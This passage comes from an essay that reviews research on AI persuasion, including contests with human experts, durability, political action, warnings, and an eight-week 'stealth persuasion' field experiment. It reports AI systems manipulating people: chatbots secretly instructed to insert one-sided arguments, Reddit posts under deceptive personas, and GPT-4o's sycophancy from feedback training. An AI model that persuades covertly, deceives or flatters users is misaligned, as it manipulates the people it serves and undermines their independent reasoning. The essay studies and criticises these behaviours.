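| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |
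| 19 professional canvassers | Received the policies a week ahead | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from their experiment alone, while its other leads use its average across three experiments. The coaching tool showed debaters how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their improvement of about 1 pp was too small to distinguish from chance.

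No individual did better than the AI's average. The best human estimate was 9.9 pp, compared with 13.9 pp for AI in the same experiments. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

This answers Barnes's question for short text conversations between strangers, where AI is more persuasive than very good human persuaders. But her question also covered the influence of partners and new groups of friends. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test friends or partners, or conversation by voice or in person. They note that a message from someone the reader already knows can be unusually effective.

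### Information or rhetoric

Barnes guessed that persuading most people depends largely on standard tactics, rhetorical flourish, and faking empathy and group membership. The experiments on attitudes suggest that the amount of information matters more.

The *Science* study compared eight sets of instructions. Telling models to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the participant's own moral values did worse than the simple instruction, as did deep canvassing, a technique that relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 pp more persuasion.

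The contest with human experts included a more direct test. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7.

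Warmth and emphatic language don't explain the AI's lead well. The AI used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people talk aloud with an AI about feminism. The AI almost always flattered or accommodated them, but this was not associated with changes of opinion. It did affect how people experienced the conversation, which could matter for a companion bot, since people have to want to come back.

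The evidence that AI persuades through information is strong but incomplete. Slowing the AI down changed the length, speed and content of its messages together, so the test can't isolate the effect of the claims. Chen and colleagues used the same fact-based instructions as the *Science* study and found no overall gain in persuasion. The instructions slightly helped some models but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 pp to 12.7 pp. In the Canadian election experiment, Lin and colleagues told some models to avoid facts. This reduced the gain in voting intention for Pierre Poilievre from 7.2 pp to 2.5 pp but had no clear influence on the gain for Carney.

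It is also unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one. That last explanation would be closer to Barnes's picture of a system that merely sounds wise.

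This third possibility is a concern because, in the contest with experts, whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Barnes's argument about training depended on labellers having this same weakness.

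### How long the effects last

Barnes warned that opinions reported right after a conversation may not last. After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the *Science* study, and about a third of the effect remained in the American election experiment.

In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. Of those who had discussed policies, 2,782 rated their views again five to ten months after the conversation. AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp (uncertainty range 0.4 to 3.3 pp), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, too small to distinguish from zero.

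An effect that survives for months is unlikely to be just politeness towards the researchers, but it is small. About six-sevenths of the original change had disappeared, so one conversation of this kind clearly does not convert people permanently. Barnes's argument relied on repeated visits, and these experiments don't show whether repeated conversations maintain the effect or add to it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they do, since it found a large effect from one openly persuasive conversation but little from arguments slipped into everyday use.

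### From opinions to actions

Barnes expected professed beliefs to be easier to change than those that guide people's actions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could change what people do. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults, who talked to an AI about one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, a participant had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address.

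AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also gave about 8p more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition. The contest with human experts similarly let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21p and professional canvassers by about 7p. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on giving.

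The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Neither differs significantly from zero, though with so few points a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. Still, the fact-based strategy was among the best at increasing support for a petition but the worst at getting people to sign, raising the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. The most effective strategy for getting signatures, at 23.7 points, let the AI combine all the techniques, including emotional appeals, appeals to identity and requests for small commitments.

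Barnes's guess about standard tactics therefore fits the results for actions better than those for opinions, although every strategy worked and the differences were modest. The result also complicates her distinction, because here AI got people to act without changing their minds much. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the effect on attitudes among those who didn't. An organisation could use such a system to mobilise its followers without converting anyone. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and these experiments don't show that AI could get people to make a large sacrifice.

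### A short warning as protection

Barnes's test for highly competent persuasion begins with a warning about manipulation. In the *Nature* experiments, according to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still changed their views. Orchinik and Rand (2026) measured the effect of an explicit warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Before the conversation, some participants read a few sentences warning that language models can sound confident while being wrong, that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

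In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%. Views moved by about 8 points on average without a warning, so they still moved by roughly 4 with one. Telling participants which side the AI would take did not clearly reduce the change further. The warnings did not significantly reduce participants' trust in generative AI in general.

This fits Barnes's evolutionary argument that people have some natural resistance to a party they have reason to distrust. It also supports the disclaimers she proposed for manipulative systems, which would be much easier than teaching critical thinking. But participants read the warning immediately before a single conversation, so the experiments don't show whether it would still work after many conversations with the same assistant. Orchinik and Rand also didn't test the warning on an AI that was correcting a false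 belief. If it made people equally resistant to correction, it would also weaken the effect of the conversations that had reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

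## Persuasion in ordinary use, and the five-year scenarios in 2026

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to discuss a political question with an AI. Someone planning a trip with a chatbot may never bring up politics. In November 2026 Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla published *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the closest test so far of Barnes's assistant bot.

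The researchers built a chatbot with web search, a voice mode and a daily news digest, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For 1,422 people, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the person's view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It was to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation offered a natural opening. Slipping arguments into talk about something else is called stealth persuasion. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot for the eight weeks, and 632 of them then had one overt conversation, openly devoted to changing their view.

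Stealth persuasion shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations (SD) and the overt conversation by 0.36 SD, where an SD is a measure of how much people's answers normally vary. The researchers also treated one survey question, on paying every adult $1,500 a month, as a ballot. Stealth persuasion changed the vote by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, and the overt conversation changed it by 21 points.

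The tenfold gap is partly due to timing. The researchers measured the overt effect right after the conversation, but a stealth participant might have last seen the argument weeks earlier. If the overt effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the *Science* study, about 0.14 SD would remain after a month, which is still four times the stealth effect.

### Why eight weeks did so little

After five weeks, only a third of participants had encountered the argument about basic income, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics for conversation. Even so, 40% of the stealth group finished without any mention of basic income.

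The researchers chose basic income partly because it comes up easily in talk about jobs and money. Only 0.3% of conversations on their platform concerned immigration, and 0.04% concerned abortion. They also cite Anthropic's finding that about 0.51% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss elections or voting two or three times a year. Requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of conversations.

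Low exposure explains only part of the result. The secret instruction raised the share of people who heard the assigned side by 51 percentage points, so the researchers divided the overall effect by 0.51 to estimate the effect on those who heard it. This gave 0.068 SD, still less than a fifth of the overt effect. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but their views shifted no further.

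A passing remark may be too weak to change views. The sentences about basic income totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, against 212 in the overt chat. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had a similar secret instruction. Participants' views shifted by 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD of that shift remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion can therefore work when the person is already discussing the subject.

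Participants in the stealth group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and to feel that it was trying to persuade them, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they did not use it measurably less during the study. A company that tried harder to persuade users would probably lose more goodwill. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and the public noticed quickly.

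The experiment leaves out much of what worried Barnes. Participants had known the chatbot for only four weeks before the persuasion began, and nobody designed it to form an emotional bond with them. Their average trust in it had risen only from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5, which is far from the deference she described. All groups received the same lead story in their news digest, so the study does not test an assistant that filters a person's news to favour one side. The researchers also used only instructions, without training a model to persuade. A determined company could train a model to persuade, design it to form emotional bonds and have it filter users' news for years.

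### The dispute over laboratory and world

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, thinks that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He thinks changing a view somebody already holds is harder still. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A chatbot's words cost almost nothing, but the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which limits the saving to between a quarter and a half.

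Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) described a growing number of campaigns whose chatbots text voters, record what they care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used one despite being "personally pretty against AI." NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reported that some companies train their bots to sound like the candidate, and that people in the political texting business disagree about whether this will transform campaigning or just annoy voters.

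*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that only 1.7% of the people one campaign targeted replied to its chatbots, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, if the campaign texted 10,000 people, 170 would reply and 17 to 34 would stay. Even if the chatbot changed the vote of one in five who stayed, the campaign would gain only three to seven votes. This is Tadepalli's best evidence, although it comes from a single campaign.

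His argument from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187m on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending. If the advertisements had changed minds, he reasons, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Many other things can make polls wrong, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. The experiments also found large effects from conversations with AI, which is a different use of the technology from making advertisements.

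The writer Linch, of the research organisation Forethought, accepts that there is currently a gap. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) puts AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. This estimate covers relationships, mass movements and deception as well as debate, and gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the experiments.

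But experiments may also understate what AI can do, because ethical researchers don't let it lie freely. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o that used a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. When OpenAI asked contractors to rate the model's arguments, they scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers in Zurich secretly posted its arguments on the forum, using accounts that posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, they reached the 98th. The comparison is suggestive, but contractors' ratings and changed minds are different measures, and people on that forum have already agreed to listen.

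By December, Linch thought it reasonably likely that AI would soon surpass the best human persuaders (*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, 2026). An AI substantially better at politics than Bill Clinton, for example, would qualify, even without irresistible arguments or hypnosis. Linch also warned that such AI could entrench preferences people would have rejected on better reflection, which is close to Barnes's later view of the danger. However, because of recent evidence of faster AI research, Linch now thought superhuman persuasion somewhat less likely to arrive before AI could fully automate that research. Barnes's probabilities depended on a similar question of which would come first.

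The two sides disagree more about whether attention will stay scarce than about 2026. A campaign's chatbot has to interrupt a stranger, but people open an assistant or a companion by choice. Simon and Tadepalli therefore have a strong case about campaigns and a weaker one about products people already use every day. The field experiment found that the obstacle in those products is that politics rarely comes up. A company could partly remove it by changing what the product talks about.

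### The five-year predictions

Many young people now use AI companions. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Most gave their AI companionship a middling rating, but ratings varied by country. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of the Poles.

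A survey by the Christian youth organisation Young Life in 11 countries found that a similar share of young people, about a third, had an AI companion. Most of those who did found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) reported that 27% of US adult internet users have significant social or emotional interactions with AI. A third of those, or about 9% of the total, considered the AI a friend.

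These figures support the attachment part of Barnes's companion-bot scenario. They don't show whether the AI influences people's opinions as a partner would, or whether its operator tries to control those opinions.

Governments have mostly regulated companion chatbots without banning them. China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 that would make providers get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to minors and remind users to take a break after two hours. The draft did not ban romantic chatbots for adults. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires reminders to minors every three hours and measures to keep sexually explicit material from them. New York requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts.

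Barnes's prediction about flattery came true in a well-documented case. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted numbers suggesting that the users who tried it liked it.

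This is the mechanism Barnes described. OpenAI's quick reversal is less like her central scenario, where nobody makes a real effort to fix the problem. But the flattery was so obvious that users mocked it, and a milder version could pass the same tests and stay in use.

The table compares these developments with Barnes's predictions for 2026 in *Risks from AI persuasion*.

| Prediction for 2026 | What happened | Result |
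|---|---|---|
| Almost all teenagers try a companion, and 30% of young single people use one regularly (pessimistic) | A third of 15- to 22-year-olds in Gallup's survey had used AI as a companion; the figure does not separate single people or regular users | Partly |
| About 5% of people use romantic chatbots, with some embarrassment (optimistic) | Surveys show wide emotional use, but these figures do not isolate romance | Unknown |
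| China prohibits romantic and sexual chatbots (central) | Draft rules restricted emotional companions; a general ban on pornography already covered sexual content | Partly |
| No romantic chatbots for under-18s (optimistic) | California restricted sexual content for minors but did not ban companions | Partly |
| Western governments make AI pass on official guidance, for instance about voting (central) | The California and New York companion laws contain no such duty | Not in these states |
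| Training on user feedback rewards assistants for supporting users' existing views (central) | OpenAI partly blamed user ratings for GPT-4o's sycophancy | Borne out |
| Users become fairly locked in to one assistant (central) | Participants in the field experiment could carry their preferences to a new chatbot in a file, but the researchers paid them to use it | Unknown |
| People may not tolerate AI personas with political views (optimistic) | Campaigns used them anyway; at one, 1.7% of voters replied | Partly |

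Barnes was more accurate about what people and companies would do with AI than about how governments would respond. No single scenario fits, because companion use is closest to the pessimistic scenario and the effect of user feedback best matches the central one.

### What AI companies' policies cover

Barnes wanted AI companies to prohibit persuasive uses of their models, but their published policies are narrower. OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four dangers in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its plan for testing models for severe risks. It removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and planned to rely instead on rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the abilities it monitors in its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. In August 2025 Anthropic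 replaced a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with narrower bans on deceptive political uses and on targeting voters. These choices avoid the difficulty of banning all persuasion, but they leave room for a chatbot that argues openly for a candidate, the kind of conversation that had large effects in experiments.

Companies have followed her advice on model behaviour more closely. In its Model Spec, OpenAI bars its models from flattering users or steering them towards the model's own agenda. In its constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, Anthropic also rules out manipulation and asks Claude to protect people's ability to reason for themselves. But Anthropic trains Claude on a broad set of values, whereas Barnes wanted companies to put truthfulness and neutrality first. The GPT-4o episode showed that a written rule has little effect if training rewards something else.

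### Effects on society as a whole

The best measurement of persuasion in everyday use is the field experiment's shift of about one percentage point, and the true effect may be zero. Suppose half of all voters used one company's chatbot, half of those disagreed with the company's position, and stealth persuasion won over one in a hundred of them. The company would gain a quarter of a percentage point of the total vote. That could decide a very close election, but it would not create the sealed-off ideological groups that Barnes feared.

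Evidence about state propaganda is thinner. In OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, from 2024, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, as Tadepalli noted. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. OpenAI caught these operations, and they used models that are now old, so they don't show what a more careful government can do in 2026. The report also doesn't measure AI's effect on censorship.

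AI also affects what people know when nobody is trying to persuade them. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew survey cited in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). McQue also reported that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates. By contrast, in nine trials collected by Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 SD on average. The same doubt applies to these trials as to the experiments on political persuasion, because the researchers set up the conversations and believers may seldom start one themselves.

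No one yet knows whether AI is making societies more divided or their beliefs harder to revise. Barnes expected those changes to come through children and converts over many years, and surveys of chatbot use can't detect them. Even the simpler question of whether AI isolates people is unsettled. In Gallup's survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gault noted that the researchers could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI or AI changes their social lives. About 93% of all the young people surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship.
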